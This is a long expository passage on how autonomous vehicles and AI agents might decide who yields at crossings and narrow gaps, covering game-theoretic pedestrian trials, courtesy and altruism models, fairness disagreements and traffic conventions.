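The Leeds and Lincoln researchers then estimated how bad real people consider a crash. They recorded how people moved, computed the best play for many pairs of values (one for how bad a crash is, one for how bad a turn of delay is), and found the pair under which the recorded moves were most likely.

Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018) began with a board game, described in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*. Sixteen people played in pairs, with each player's token starting ten squares from a crossing. On each turn both players secretly picked a card marked 1 or 2, then revealed their cards and moved at the same time. After three games, the researchers offered two chocolates to whoever crossed first, one to the other player, and none to either if they collided. Collisions became more frequent. The best-fitting penalty for a crash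 was about zero in both versions, so the players behaved as though only time mattered.

Camara and colleagues next tested the game on foot, drawing the same cross-shaped course on an indoor floor in squares of 0.4 metres. Nine pairs of staff and students from Lincoln's computer science department played five games each. About every two seconds, both players held up their cards, as in rock, paper, scissors, and walked the number of squares shown while a laser scanner tracked them. In the best fit, a crash counted as a loss of 30 units and each turn of delay as a loss of 45, so these walkers would have accepted a collision to save two thirds of a turn, a little over a second. The fit also treated 11% of their moves as random.

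People care much more about avoiding real collisions than these players did. The researchers blamed the setting, because the players knew the laboratory was safe, seem to have treated the game as a race, and were bumping into fellow volunteers rather than strangers or cars.

In the 2021 study, Camara and colleagues used virtual reality to add a car to the game, and asked participants to cross a virtual road as they would in everyday life. The car approached from 40 metres away at 30 kilometres per hour and slowed to 15 when the model's output was to yield, but it never stopped. Nobody told the participants that software was driving it. In the first experiment, 11 people crossed before the car in only 6 of 55 meetings. In the second, nine people crossed first in 12 of 130. In the third, six people met a small pod on a park path. The pod slowed to 4 kilometres per hour, and they crossed first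 in 30 of 88 meetings. The researchers attributed this greater boldness to the slower speed, not to the pod's looks.

In all three experiments, the best fit assigned 330 units to a crash and zero to time. The exact number means little, because a time value of zero gives no exchange rate between seconds and crashes, and the researchers say the data may not distinguish 330 from infinity. Most participants slowed as soon as they saw the car, which the researchers acknowledge departs from the model's strategy. Someone who simply keeps out of the way of cars would have produced much the same data.

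In the second and third experiments, participants also judged which of the car's successive driving styles seemed more natural. In their favourite styles, the car reconsidered about three times a second. Some participants later rejected settings they had approved several times, so this figure is a rough guide at best.

Soni and Fox ran the trial with a real vehicle, a one-seat pod called OpenPodcar2. Soni's Lincoln thesis, *Game theoretic interactions between pedestrians and autonomous vehicles* (2024), gave an earlier account of the project. Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed in front of the pod 20 times. They were told in printed instructions that it would change its speed to let them pass or try to pass in front of them, as a human driver would.

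For safety, the pod could not exceed 0.2 metres per second, slower than most delivery robots. To match this speed, the volunteers had to place one foot in every floor tile, which cut their walking speed to less than a third of normal. The software could not treat pedestrians as obstacles, because the ordinary safety systems would then have stopped the pod and ended the game. A passenger therefore held a switch that cut the power when released. If the passenger had to release it, the volunteer counted as "dead" and the crossing as failed.

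The recordings contained 572 moments at which the two were on course to collide. The pedestrian won 57% of these contests and the pod 43%. That split is weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the experimenter kept the contests close by moving the pod's starting point closer after each loss and further back after each win. How yielding changed with distance is more informative. Almost nobody had yielded at 4 metres from the crossing, nearly everybody had by the end, and the curve in between followed the model closely until the last metre. There, the model predicts that about half of those still in the contest will yield, but almost all did.

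The best-fitting penalty for a crash was 3 seconds, whereas the pod's own software assumed 100. In the example above, lowering the penalty from 100 seconds to 3 cuts the chance of yielding at ten boxes from 52% to 3%, so a low fitted penalty means that people held out until late.

| Trial | People | Best-fitting cost of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Board game | 16 | About nothing |
| Walking on a floor grid | 18 | Two thirds of a turn |
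| Virtual reality | 11, 9 and 6, some of them the same people | Too large to measure |
| Real vehicle at 0.2 metres per second | 27 | 3 seconds |

The estimates vary with how much danger people thought they were in. Researchers can't let a car hit anyone, so a threat in the laboratory is either imaginary or nearly harmless because the vehicle moves at walking pace or slower. The passenger had to stop the pod three times, and each time the volunteer said afterwards that they had been testing the person with the switch and would not otherwise have pushed so hard. These three were sure that the vehicle would stop, and they did what the freezing robot problem predicts.

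The trials make it plausible that people hold out against a vehicle and then give way, roughly as in sequential chicken. They don't show that the method stops the vehicle from freezing. None of them compared the game-playing vehicle with one that always yields, which is the most important test of this view. Soni and Fox also say that another model may fit their data better, and they have published the data so that others can look for one.

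### Threatening people

Sequential chicken implies that if a car can only yield or drive on, its makers must program it to drive at people occasionally. Suppose a fleet has 25,000 contested meetings with pedestrians a day and drives on in two out of every 10,000. Five times a day, a car would not stop for a person who stepped out. Most people would wait, but somebody who was drunk or very young might step out anyway.

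A human driver may be just as dangerous, but not on purpose. Pedestrians stay on the kerb because a driver might make a mistake or be in a bad mood. A company that wrote the same risk into its software would be choosing in advance that some people get hit. The 2022 review notes that a court might consider this premeditated, and premeditated killing is murder. Camara and Fox, who invented the model, also object to deliberate collision, calling it "clearly an undesirable and unethical solution" in *Game Theory, Proxemics and Trust for Self-Driving Car Social Navigation*.

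Camara and Fox reply that the mathematics requires a penalty, but not a particular kind. A one in 10,000 chance of losing 100,000 seconds is an expected loss of 10 seconds. So is an even chance of something that a person would give up 20 seconds to avoid, and it need not injure anyone. The penalty could be, for example, a horn or a jet of water, but they prefer to have the vehicle come uncomfortably close.

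The anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into zones, with intimate space reaching to 0.45 metres, personal space to 1.2 metres and social space to 3.6. Camara and Fox relate these to the physics of stopping. For a vehicle moving at speed *v* towards the path of a person who walks at speed *u*, they define two distances:

- crash distance = *v* × (vehicle's reaction time) + *v*² / (2*μg*)
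- escape distance = *v* × (person's reaction time) + (vehicle's width) × *v* / *u*

Here *μ* is the grip of the tyres and *g* is gravity. Inside the crash distance nobody can prevent a collision. Beyond the escape distance the person can get clear unaided. They call the range between these distances the trust zone, where the vehicle can still stop but the person can't get out of its way, so she depends on it to stop.

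For a car 2 metres wide travelling at 5 metres per second (18 kilometres per hour), the crash distance is 4.3 metres and the escape distance is 12.1 metres. These figures assume that *μ* is 0.7, that the car reacts in half a second and the person in one second, and that the person walks at 1.4 metres per second. If the car is 8 metres away and still hasn't slowed, it has room to stop, but she can't get clear in time unless it does slow. For a pavement robot 0.6 metres wide at walking pace, the zone between the two distances runs only from about 0.8 to 2 metres. With a vehicle at walking pace, Camara and Fox's formulas reproduce the size of Hall's social zone to within 4%.

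The low crash penalty in the real-vehicle trial, equivalent to losing 3 seconds, may be a sign that this works. Soni and Fox suggest that people were partly avoiding closeness, not only contact. Their model assigns the same penalty to both, so the data can't separate the two. The harmlessness of a pod moving at 0.2 metres per second would explain the low figure just as well.

Discomfort may not hold people back for long. Someone who knows that the car will stop a metre short only has to endure an unpleasant moment, and commuters on packed trains put up with much closer strangers every day. The discomfort would also affect some people more than others. A teenager who steps out for fun might enjoy it, while an older woman who had misjudged the car's speed might be frightened into a fall. Deliberately causing discomfort may be illegal too. Texas and New Hampshire require delivery robots to yield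 to pedestrians, and crowding people to make them move would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

A milder kind of claiming avoids most of this. A car that reaches a gap first can drive on while the pedestrian is still on the kerb, but brake if she steps out. This doesn't threaten her, and she waits only the few seconds she would have waited for any driver. But if she knows the car will brake, she can step out anyway, which is the problem this view began with. Such a car depends on people being willing to take turns, though in the laboratory games most people yielded in Chicken even to an AI.

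### People who miscalculate

Everything so far assumes that each player works out its best move and trusts the other to do the same. Dang's doctoral thesis, *Social-aware autonomous vehicle-pedestrian coupled decision-making and behavior planning* (2026), drops that assumption. Dang first linked a driving simulator to a virtual-reality suit so that a human driver and a human pedestrian could meet in the same virtual street. Pedestrians' decisions to cross depended most on the car's distance and whether it was speeding up or slowing down.

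The thesis then gives both the car and the pedestrian a limited kind of reasoning called a quantal cognitive hierarchy. "Quantal" means that a player picks better options more often, but not every time. "Cognitive hierarchy" means that players differ in how many steps ahead they think. The simplest player ignores the other's reasoning, the next allows for a partner of that simple kind, and so on. The car starts with a guess about how rational the pedestrian is, revises it as she moves, and searches through possible futures for its best response.

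In Dang's simulations, a single policy makes the car claim its turn or yield according to what the pedestrian does, with no fixed probability of going ahead regardless. In three meetings, the car starts at 9.3 metres per second and the pedestrian is almost standing still. When she stays where she is, the car slows only to 8.6 metres per second after 3.2 seconds. When she sets off at 1.2 metres per second and keeps walking, it brakes to 2.1 by 4.8 seconds. When she sets off and then slows, it continues at 6.6.

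Dang reports that the car did well on safety and efficiency and drove more smoothly than the human drivers in the simulator. But the simulated pedestrians reasoned exactly as they do in the car's model, which makes them easier to predict than real strangers.

Fallible pedestrians also weaken the case for threats. A threat protects people only if they notice it and respond. If one person in a hundred steps out without looking, a car that carries on in two of every 10,000 meetings will hit about two people in every million meetings, and the threat could not have deterred any of them. A car that watches for signs of a mistake and gives way when it sees one can avoid most of those collisions and still go first when people stand back.

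### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo has been moving this way in practice. Its representatives explained the cars' more assertive driving to The Wall Street Journal without speaking of threatening anyone. Their remarks are consistent with a car that sets off sooner, leaves smaller gaps and still brakes for whoever is in front of it.

Even so, pedestrians who have seen Waymos fail to stop now doubt that the cars will always yield, as sequential chicken requires. That doubt comes from the software's possibly wrong predictions of who will cross, rather than from a deliberate gamble. Relying on such predictions is easier to defend than programming a threat, though the difference matters little to someone standing at the crossing.

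A company has more to lose from a misjudgement than a human driver does, because its cars all run much the same software and a regulator can restrict them all at once. In November 2026 California banned Waymo from the state's freeways after a series of incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company then suspended freeway driving nationwide and recalled its cars because of how they handled closed freeway lanes and junctions where police were directing traffic by hand. The case shows how quickly a whole fleet can lose access to a road, though the faults did not involve claiming a turn from a pedestrian.

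Assertiveness also works only on someone who will back down. The Waymo that kept inching forward in Austin might have made a hesitant human driver give way, but the Zoox robotaxi it met did not back down.

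## The view that whoever loses more by waiting should go first

When two cars meet on a single-track lane, the one nearer a passing place usually backs up, because reversing is less trouble for its driver. On this view, an AI agent should likewise give way to a stranger that would lose more by waiting, and otherwise go first. If both parties follow the rule and agree about the losses, exactly one goes first, and the delay falls on the one that loses less by waiting.

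This rule favours the party with more to lose from a delay, whereas sequential chicken favours the party with less to lose from a crash. Under this rule the person will often go first, but an automated ambulance may go ahead of someone strolling to a café.

### Putting a number on consideration

Psychologists measure how much people care about each other's outcomes with social value orientation, the weight a person gives to another's outcome relative to her own, written as an angle. In a standard questionnaire, she chooses between ways of splitting points with a stranger. One question offers nine splits, from 100 points for her and 50 for the stranger to the reverse. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, apply the idea to drivers with this formula, where *φ* is the angle:

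utility = cos(*φ*) × own outcome + sin(*φ*) × other's outcome.

At 0 degrees the driver cares only about their own outcome, and at 90 degrees only about the other's. At 45 degrees the driver weighs both equally, which gives exactly the rule above. At −45 degrees the driver wants to do better than the other.

Suppose an agent would lose 5 seconds by yielding and the stranger would lose 8. The agent's utilities are:

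- if it claims and the stranger waits: −8 × sin(*φ*)
- if it yields and the stranger goes: −5 × cos(*φ*)

Yielding is better when 8 × sin(*φ*) is greater than 5 × cos(*φ*), which means tan(*φ*) is greater than 5/8. The agent therefore yields only if its angle exceeds about 32 degrees. The stranger, who has more to lose, yields only if tan(*φ*) is greater than 8/5, which means an angle above about 58 degrees.

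These demands are moderate. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) quotes bands that classify a person as prosocial between about 22 and 57 degrees and as altruistic above that. Schwarting and colleagues cite surveys in which about half of people are prosocial and about 40% are individualists, who care mainly about themselves.

### When both are too considerate

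The thresholds also show how the method fails. Geary and Gouk (2020), in *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards*, worked out when two such agents clash. Each agent picks the passing order it prefers and assumes the other will accept that order. The results below are for stakes of 5 and 8 seconds.

| Agent's angle (5 seconds at stake) | Stranger's angle (8 seconds at stake) | What happens |
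|---|---|---|
| 20° | 20° | Both claim |
| 45° | 45° | The agent yields, and 5 seconds are lost |
| 20° | 70° | The stranger yields, and 8 seconds are lost |
| 70° | 70° | Both yield |

Two very considerate agents get stuck for the same reason as two very cautious ones. Each would rather lose its own 5 or 8 seconds than delay the other, so neither moves. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, found a related pattern in human crossings, which go best when the two parties' angles add up to about 90 degrees.

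If each angle is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 90 degrees, Geary and Gouk's formula gives the share of pairs that clash. Write *a* and *b* for the two thresholds:

share that clash = (*ab* + (90 − *a*)(90 − *b*)) / 90².

With thresholds of 32 and 58 degrees, 46% of pairs clash. The share rises to 50% when the stakes are equal, the same as if each agent tossed a coin, and falls to 12% if the stranger would lose 50 seconds by waiting instead of 8. The rule therefore works well only when one agent would lose much more than the other. When two similar taxis meet in a narrow street, as in Austin, there is almost no difference in stakes to compare.

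When two agents both claim the right to go first, or both yield, they lose most of the time that giving way was meant to save. Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020), in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car changing lanes beside another. When one car gave way, the manoeuvre took 4.87 or 6.25 seconds on average, depending on which car yielded. When both claimed, it took 9.89 seconds on average, and when both yielded it took 10, the simulation's time limit. An agent that notices the standstill can switch, but if the other switches too, they clash again. *Imagined Potential Games* (2024) proposes that a stuck agent replan as though the other intended to stay where it is. This works if one agent does it, but if both do, they can deadlock again.

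More concern for others does not always help in other settings either. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports on simulated agents that had to keep a shared resource clean. The agents contributed more as the researchers made them less selfish, but equality and mutual benefit both fell sharply when selfishness was close to zero.

Geary and Gouk propose that each agent allow for how considerate the other is, which cuts the share of clashes at equal stakes from 50% to 39%. This assumes that both know each other's payoffs and degree of altruism, which strangers do not. But people do seem to adjust to what they expect. In the lane-change study, 11 participants drove beside a simulated car after hearing that it would be more or less aggressive than they were. The car behaved the same way each time, but participants consistently merged behind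 it when they expected aggression and ahead of it when they didn't. A single angle can't explain this, because their concern for the other driver had presumably not changed. The result isn't good evidence for mutual altruism either, since a selfish player of chicken would also give way to an opponent she expected to go first.

### The courtesy term

Another way to build in consideration is to charge the car for the trouble it causes. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, give a car this cost to minimize:

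total cost = own cost + *λ* × max(0, other driver's cost − other driver's cost in the alternative).

The number *λ* sets how courteous the car is. The "alternative" is an imagined version of the meeting, used as a baseline. The car gets a penalty for making the other driver worse off than in that baseline but no reward for making her better off. Sun and colleagues base this on the finding that people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

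They consider three baselines: the car is absent, it is there only to help the other driver, or it carries on as it was. To compare them, they simulated a human driver turning right into the path of a car coming from her left. The times below, in seconds, come from the worked case and are added for illustration.

| Baseline | Her loss in the baseline | Charge to the car for going first | What the courteous car did |
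|---|---|---|---|
| The car is absent | 0 | 8*λ* | Yielded |
| The car only helps her | 0 | 8*λ* | Yielded |
| The car carries on | 8 | 0 | Went first |

With either of the first two baselines, the car's loss is 8*λ* if it goes first and 5 if it yields, so it yields when *λ* exceeds 5/8. This is the tangent of 32 degrees, so the calculation is the same as before. Two cars that both set *λ* at 2 would both yield, because each would count the other's loss double, making it larger than its own loss of 5 or 8 seconds.

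If the baseline is the car carrying on as it was, the car counts as courteous without slowing down, because she would have had to wait anyway and the car adds nothing to her loss. Two cars that both used this baseline would both claim the gap. So choosing a baseline means deciding who was entitled to the gap, which is the question courtesy was supposed to answer. Sun and colleagues call the first baseline very generous, and doubt that the second is fair to a car with a passenger. They suggest making cars more courteous when nobody is on board.

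Sun and colleagues' simulated cars left larger gaps as *λ* rose and waited in the middle of a junction before turning left. To see whether people drive this way, the researchers fitted cost functions to 100 recorded lane changes on a Californian motorway and tested them on another 53. The version with a courtesy term produced paths closer to the real ones. This fits the idea that drivers care about the inconvenience they cause, although a driver who only wanted to avoid being hit from behind would also leave a larger gap.

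*Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) defines courtesy by the other driver's behaviour instead of her losses. The car scores higher the closer she stays to what she would probably have done without it. Like Sun and colleagues' car, it still needs a good model of her.

### Estimating a stranger's orientation

Schwarting and colleagues tried to estimate how considerate a driver is, expressed as an angle, from how she drives. Their software predicts the path a driver would follow for each angle in a range and favours the angles whose predictions best match what she does. It repeats this throughout the meeting.

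A test on 92 motorway merges compared the method with a baseline in which each driver treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes. The figures are squared errors in predicted position.

| Model of the drivers | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| They respond to each other, but are all selfish | 5% |
| Each has the best-fitting fixed angle | 18% |
| Each has an angle that the software keeps updating | 25% |

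Most of the improvement came from the angle. The updated angle cut the error by about a fifth compared with the model of selfish drivers.

It is less clear that the angle measures how much a driver cares. In the merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe in detail, the second driver looked selfish after two seconds, more considerate after five, when she dropped back to open a gap, and selfish again once the other car was in. Her character is unlikely to have changed twice in a few seconds, so the angle seems partly to measure whether she is slowing down at that moment. That is useful for prediction but may come too late to decide who should go. In a simulated merge, the estimate was unreliable until the two cars had begun to affect each other.

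Predicting who will yield is also different from deciding who should. In another simulation, an automated car waiting to turn left let two selfish drivers pass and turned in front of an altruistic one who slowed down. Turning then is safe, but it delays the considerate driver even if she is in more of a hurry.

*SocialTraj* (2025) builds social value orientation into a program that predicts vehicles' paths, and *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses it to infer whether another driver intends to yield. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) has a language model predict a person's choices in a social dilemma from her questionnaire answers. According to the title, the answers improved the match with human behaviour, but a taxi has no such answers from the driver it meets.

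### Hidden and exaggerated needs

An agent usually can't tell how much of a hurry a stranger is in. *SocialDriveGen* (2025), a paper on generating simulated traffic, points out that drivers generally can't observe each other's goals. It concludes that a driver can realistically care only about what she can infer, such as the other driver's safety and comfort.

Knowing only the average stranger's loss would do little harm if the agent's choice were all that mattered. Suppose the agent would lose 5 seconds by yielding, and strangers' losses are spread evenly between 0 and 16 seconds. An agent that knows only the average, 8 seconds, yields every time and loses 5 seconds per meeting. If it knew each stranger's exact loss, and strangers went along with its choice, the average time lost by whoever yields would fall only to 4.2 seconds.

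The larger problem is that the two parties may reach different answers. A woman who is early for an appointment may know that she would lose only 2 seconds' worth of annoyance by waiting. If she guesses that the taxi's passenger would lose 5, she yields. But the taxi also yields, because it assumes that she would lose the average of 8. The two can't use a need as a cue when only one of them knows about it.

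A rule that rewards need also gives people a reason to exaggerate it. A driver who accelerates towards a gap looks as though she is in a hurry, whether or not she is. Once people learn that the machine gives way to drivers who seem hurried, more of them will drive that way.

People often respond generously to a stranger who seems to need something. In *A Market for Time Fairness and Efficiency in Waiting Lines*, Oberholzer-Gee (2006) ran an experiment in which strangers offered people in queues up to 10 dollars to let them cut in. A majority agreed, and more did so when the offer was higher, but only a small minority took the money. People may have treated the size of the offer more as a sign of how badly the stranger needed to go first than as a price. The strangers presumably had no real emergency, so the experiment also suggests that a claim of need can easily succeed even when it is false.

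The best reply is to rely on signs of need that are visible and hard to fake. An ambulance has a siren, which the law forbids ordinary drivers to use. A man on crutches, a woman carrying a wardrobe and a cyclist halfway up a steep hill plainly lose more by stopping than an empty robot does. Both parties can see these differences and use them to settle who goes first, and the gap in losses is large enough that they don't need exact estimates. However, many meetings offer no such sign.

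Parties that share an account system can use it to discourage exaggeration. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) proposes points that users earn by yielding and spend by going first. In an example from *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024), two cars hold 9 points each. The one in a hurry bids 6, the other bids 2, and the higher bidder gives up points to go first. The points can't be traded, so a rich driver can't buy priority, and anyone who always bids high soon runs out. But this requires a common ledger and a way to submit bids, which a taxi and a pedestrian don't have.

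### Comparing a person with a machine

Even if every need were visible, someone would have to decide how to weigh a robot's 5 seconds against a person's 8. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler and Egerstedt, 2025) adapts a principle from biology: an animal's sacrifice for a relative can be worthwhile if the relative's gain, multiplied by how closely the two are related, is at least as large as the animal's loss. For robots, the paper replaces relatedness with the importance of the other robot's task divided by the importance of the robot's own. A robot that would lose 5 seconds by yielding gives way to one that would lose 8 by waiting if this ratio is at least 5/8, the same threshold as in the courtesy calculation.

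In Butler and Egerstedt's simulation, two robots had to swap places. When one robot's task was less important, it backed up and took the longer way round. But they assigned the importance values themselves, and they acknowledge that the costs and benefits in this example are in different units. On a real pavement, a delivery company that set these values for its own robots would have an incentive to set them high.

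It is possible to avoid comparing the parties' seconds altogether. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, list several formal rules for choosing between outcomes, including one due to the mathematician John Nash. It takes each side's gain over a breakdown and chooses the outcome with the largest product. If a stall costs each side 10 seconds, the products in the worked case are:

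- agent yields: (10 − 5) × 10 = 50
- stranger yields: 10 × (10 − 8) = 20

So the agent yields, and it would yield whether the stranger's losses were measured in minutes or dollars, because changing her units multiplies both products equally. But the rule can give terrible results. Suppose an ambulance loses the equivalent of 60 seconds by yielding and 600 in a stall, while the robot still loses 5 and 10. The product is 540 × 10 = 5,400 if the ambulance yields and 600 × 5 = 3,000 if the robot does. The ambulance has to wait because it would lose so much in a stall. Most people would rather compare the two sides' losses, even roughly, and put the patient first.

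People queuing behind complicate the calculation further, because their combined delay can easily exceed the stranger's 8 seconds. Sun and colleagues' car ignores them. In one simulation, it had to use the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle, and it backed up to block the car behind until the one driver it was courteous to had gone by. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that being courteous to everyone is an unsolved problem.

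Traffic researchers have ways to count everyone's delay. In *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026), cars at a bottleneck weigh their own delay against the delay they cause to all traffic. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) penalizes each automated car for the travel time it adds to everyone else, measured by rerunning the simulation without that car. A car at a narrow gap can't make that comparison, but it can count the cars behind it. The stranger it meets may not be able to see those cars, though, and may expect it to yield.

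### Two fair rules that clash

Counting everyone also means that a lone pedestrian would wait for every full bus. Some people will think that fair because it saves the most time, while others will object that she has already waited long enough.

Suppose the agent has been waiting for 20 seconds when the stranger arrives. As before, the agent would lose 5 seconds if it yielded, and the stranger would lose 8 if it did. One maker programs its cars to minimize the total delay, so the agent should yield. Another wants to keep the longest individual wait as short as possible. Under that rule, the agent should go because yielding would raise its wait to 25 seconds.

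| Agent's rule | Stranger's rule | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Least total delay | Least total delay | The agent yields |
| Shortest longest wait | Shortest longest wait | The agent goes |
| Shortest longest wait | Least total delay | Both claim |
| Least total delay | Shortest longest wait | Both yield |

The pattern is the same as with the two makers whose cars gave priority to the north and to the south. Those makers could easily have switched because each rule was arbitrary, but here each maker has a moral reason for its rule and may think the other's is unjust.

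Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. In their simplest example, two players must choose the same option to get anything. One option gives them 4 and 1 points, and the other gives them 2 each. The first is better under an impartial rule that maximizes the total, and the second is better under an impartial rule that favours equality. Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately on repeated versions of this game and a more complex one, then paired them. Cooperation fell slightly when the agents had the same idea of fairness, and sharply when they had different ones. Separately trained agents usually cooperated in games with only one obvious way to do so.

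Their remedy is an agent that accepts several rules of fairness. When it notices that its partner is following a different rule, it picks again from its list instead of punishing the partner. Pairs of such agents failed to coordinate only if their lists had no rule in common. But a partner that accepts only one rule can exploit an agent that accepts both, because the flexible agent ends up following the partner's rule.

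Unlike strangers, the agents in the experiments also knew each other's payoffs and played repeatedly, so they could learn from a failed round. Two drivers who meet once at a narrow gap may not discover that they have different ideas of fairness until both have stopped.

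## The view that the machine should follow people's own customs

Supporters of this view want machines to pick up local customs and keep to them, as a considerate visitor would. In a hill village, for example, drivers may all let the car coming uphill go first, although nobody proposed this and no sign requires it. A driverless car there could do the same, without having to estimate anyone's hurry, frighten anyone or decide whose idea of fairness is right.

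### How strangers come to share a rule

The economist Thomas Schelling described a simple game in 1960. Two players who can't communicate each write down "heads" or "tails", and both win if they write the same word. The rules favour neither word, but a large majority of people choose heads. If 80% do, two strangers match 68% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Sugden explains in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* that standard theories of rational choice can't account for this success, because the players use details that the mathematics leaves out. An option that each player expects the other to choose because it stands out is called a focal point.

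When two parties meet at a narrow gap, one has to go and the other has to wait. To settle which does which, they need a difference between them that stands out, such as one of them coming uphill. It doesn't help if one option stands out, because if "go" seems the natural choice to both, they collide.

The philosopher David Lewis used Schelling's idea in 1969 to explain how such rules last. His account is arguably still the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). Under Lewis's definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives it, a regularity in how people act in a recurring situation is a convention if:

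- everyone conforms to it
- everyone expects everyone else to conform
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions
- everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do
- everyone would feel the same about some other regularity that is incompatible with this one.

All of this must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

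Lewis's example comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people called back, they got a busy signal, and if both waited, they stayed disconnected. In Oberlin the original caller called back, though the opposite rule would also have worked. People kept following the custom because it had worked before and they expected others to remember that too.

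This explains how a convention survives but not how it starts. Sugden (2005), in *Coordination*, imagines two drivers approaching a crossroads. Each can maintain speed, which amounts to claiming, or slow down, which amounts to yielding. The outcomes rank in the same order as in the chicken table for two cars at a narrow gap, so the losses in that table can show how a rule might begin.

Suppose drivers at first ignore which side they come from, and each claims in about 1% of meetings, as in the randomised equilibrium. By chance, drivers from the right then start to claim in 1.5% of meetings and drivers from the left in 0.5%.

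| | Average loss from claiming | Average loss from yielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver from the right** | 5 seconds | 9.98 seconds |
| **Driver from the left** | 15 seconds | 9.93 seconds |

Drivers from the right now do better by claiming the right of way, and drivers from the left do better by yielding. As more drivers notice this, the difference grows, until the driver from the right always goes first. If chance had favored drivers from the left instead, they would have priority.

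Sugden, who helped to develop this theory, points out that it depends on someone noticing the pattern before it disappears, which is difficult. At the rates above, a driver would need well over a thousand meetings on each side to tell the pattern from luck, and she could be looking at the day of the week or the colour of the cars instead. He answers that people tend to notice the same few patterns. In Oberlin, people could easily have adopted the rule "the caller calls back", but not "the caller calls back on Mondays, Thursdays and Fridays, and the other person on other days", even if it had fitted the past month's calls equally well.

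A rule is also easier to establish if people already partly follow it for some other reason. After a dropped call, the original caller could redial sooner because he had just dialled the number. A car that reaches a gap well before another is often halfway through by the time the other arrives, so drivers often follow "first come, first served" before anyone thinks of it as a rule.

Sugden lists several rules for who goes first at a crossroads, each of which has been the convention somewhere. Priority can go to the driver who will get there first, the one on the more important road, or the one coming from the right. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, attributes such differences to how precedents accumulate. People act on what they have seen others do, and chance influences which precedents accumulate early.

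Places can then keep different customs. Suppose a newcomer to a town hears about three recent meetings and copies what happened in most of them. If cars going uphill normally go first but one meeting in 20 goes the other way, she picks up the wrong rule less than 1% of the time. If cars going downhill normally go first in the next valley, that rule is just as secure there. Young illustrates this with the history of driving on the left in Europe. In a later article on social norms, Young adds that a norm can shift when circumstances or expectations change, and that some norms are more stable than others in the long run.

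### Hawks, doves and first arrivals

The biologist John Maynard Smith and his colleagues studied the same problem in animals. In their hawk-dove game, two animals want something worth 2 points. A hawk fights for it, and a dove gives way to a hawk but shares with another dove. Here, when two hawks fight, each wins half the time and loses 10 points when beaten, so they average (2 − 10)/2 = −4 points each.

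| | Other fights | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Animal fights** | −4 | 2 |
| **Animal yields** | 0 | 1 |

Let *p* be the share of animals that fight. An animal's average earnings are:

- if it fights: −4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 6*p*
- if it yields: 1 − *p*

These are equal when *p* = 0.2. If fewer animals fight, fighting does better and becomes more common, and if more fight, it becomes rarer. At 0.2, each animal averages 0.8 points per meeting. The average would be 1 if none of them ever fought, so fighting lowers it by a fifth.

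If the animals all follow the rule "the first to arrive keeps it", each earns 1 point on average, because each arrives first half the time. The table shows what would happen to a single animal that followed a different rule among them.

| The animal's rule | When it arrives first | When it arrives second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to arrive keeps it | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always yield | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
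| Always fight | 2 | −4 | −1 |
| Second to arrive takes it | 1 | −4 | −1.5 |

An agent that departs from the rule in any way earns less, so the rule is stable. The opposite rule, "the second to arrive takes it", is also stable, because the calculation is the same with "first" and "second" swapped. When a population contains followers of both rules, those who follow the more common one earn more.

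Real animals usually let whoever holds a resource keep it. *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* (Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti, 2020) cites a survey of 100 papers in which 84 species followed this rule and only one followed the reverse. One explanation it reports is that nobody could hold anything long enough to benefit from it under the reverse rule. A car that always let later arrivals go first might never get through a busy street.

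### A cue as a shared signal

Arrival order settles who gives way, as a traffic light does. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. Each player receives a recommendation from a shared source of chance, such as a coin toss, and neither can do better by ignoring it as long as the other follows theirs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who prefer different restaurants but would rather eat together than apart. Each gets 2 points for a meal together at their own favourite, 1 at the other's and 0 for eating apart. If they randomise separately, each averages two thirds of a point. If they both follow a single coin toss, each averages 1.5.

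The rule "the first to arrive goes" passes Aumann's test at the narrow gap. It always leads to one of the two stable outcomes in the game of chicken, so neither driver gains by breaking it.

Both drivers must also read the cue correctly. Let *e* be the chance that the second driver thinks she was first and goes. The first driver loses 1,000*e* by going and 10 − 5*e* by yielding, so he should follow the rule only if *e* is below about 1%. But if both cars can brake in time, and they lose only 20 seconds each when both go, he should follow it unless *e* exceeds 40%. A vague custom can therefore work well at walking pace but be dangerous at high speed.

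By Lewis's definition, "the first to arrive keeps it" is not a convention in the hawk-dove game, because each player would rather have the others yield every time than follow the rule. Two cars meeting at a narrow gap fit his definition better. A driver who is yielding wants the other car to go, because otherwise neither moves.

### Rules that formed in the laboratory

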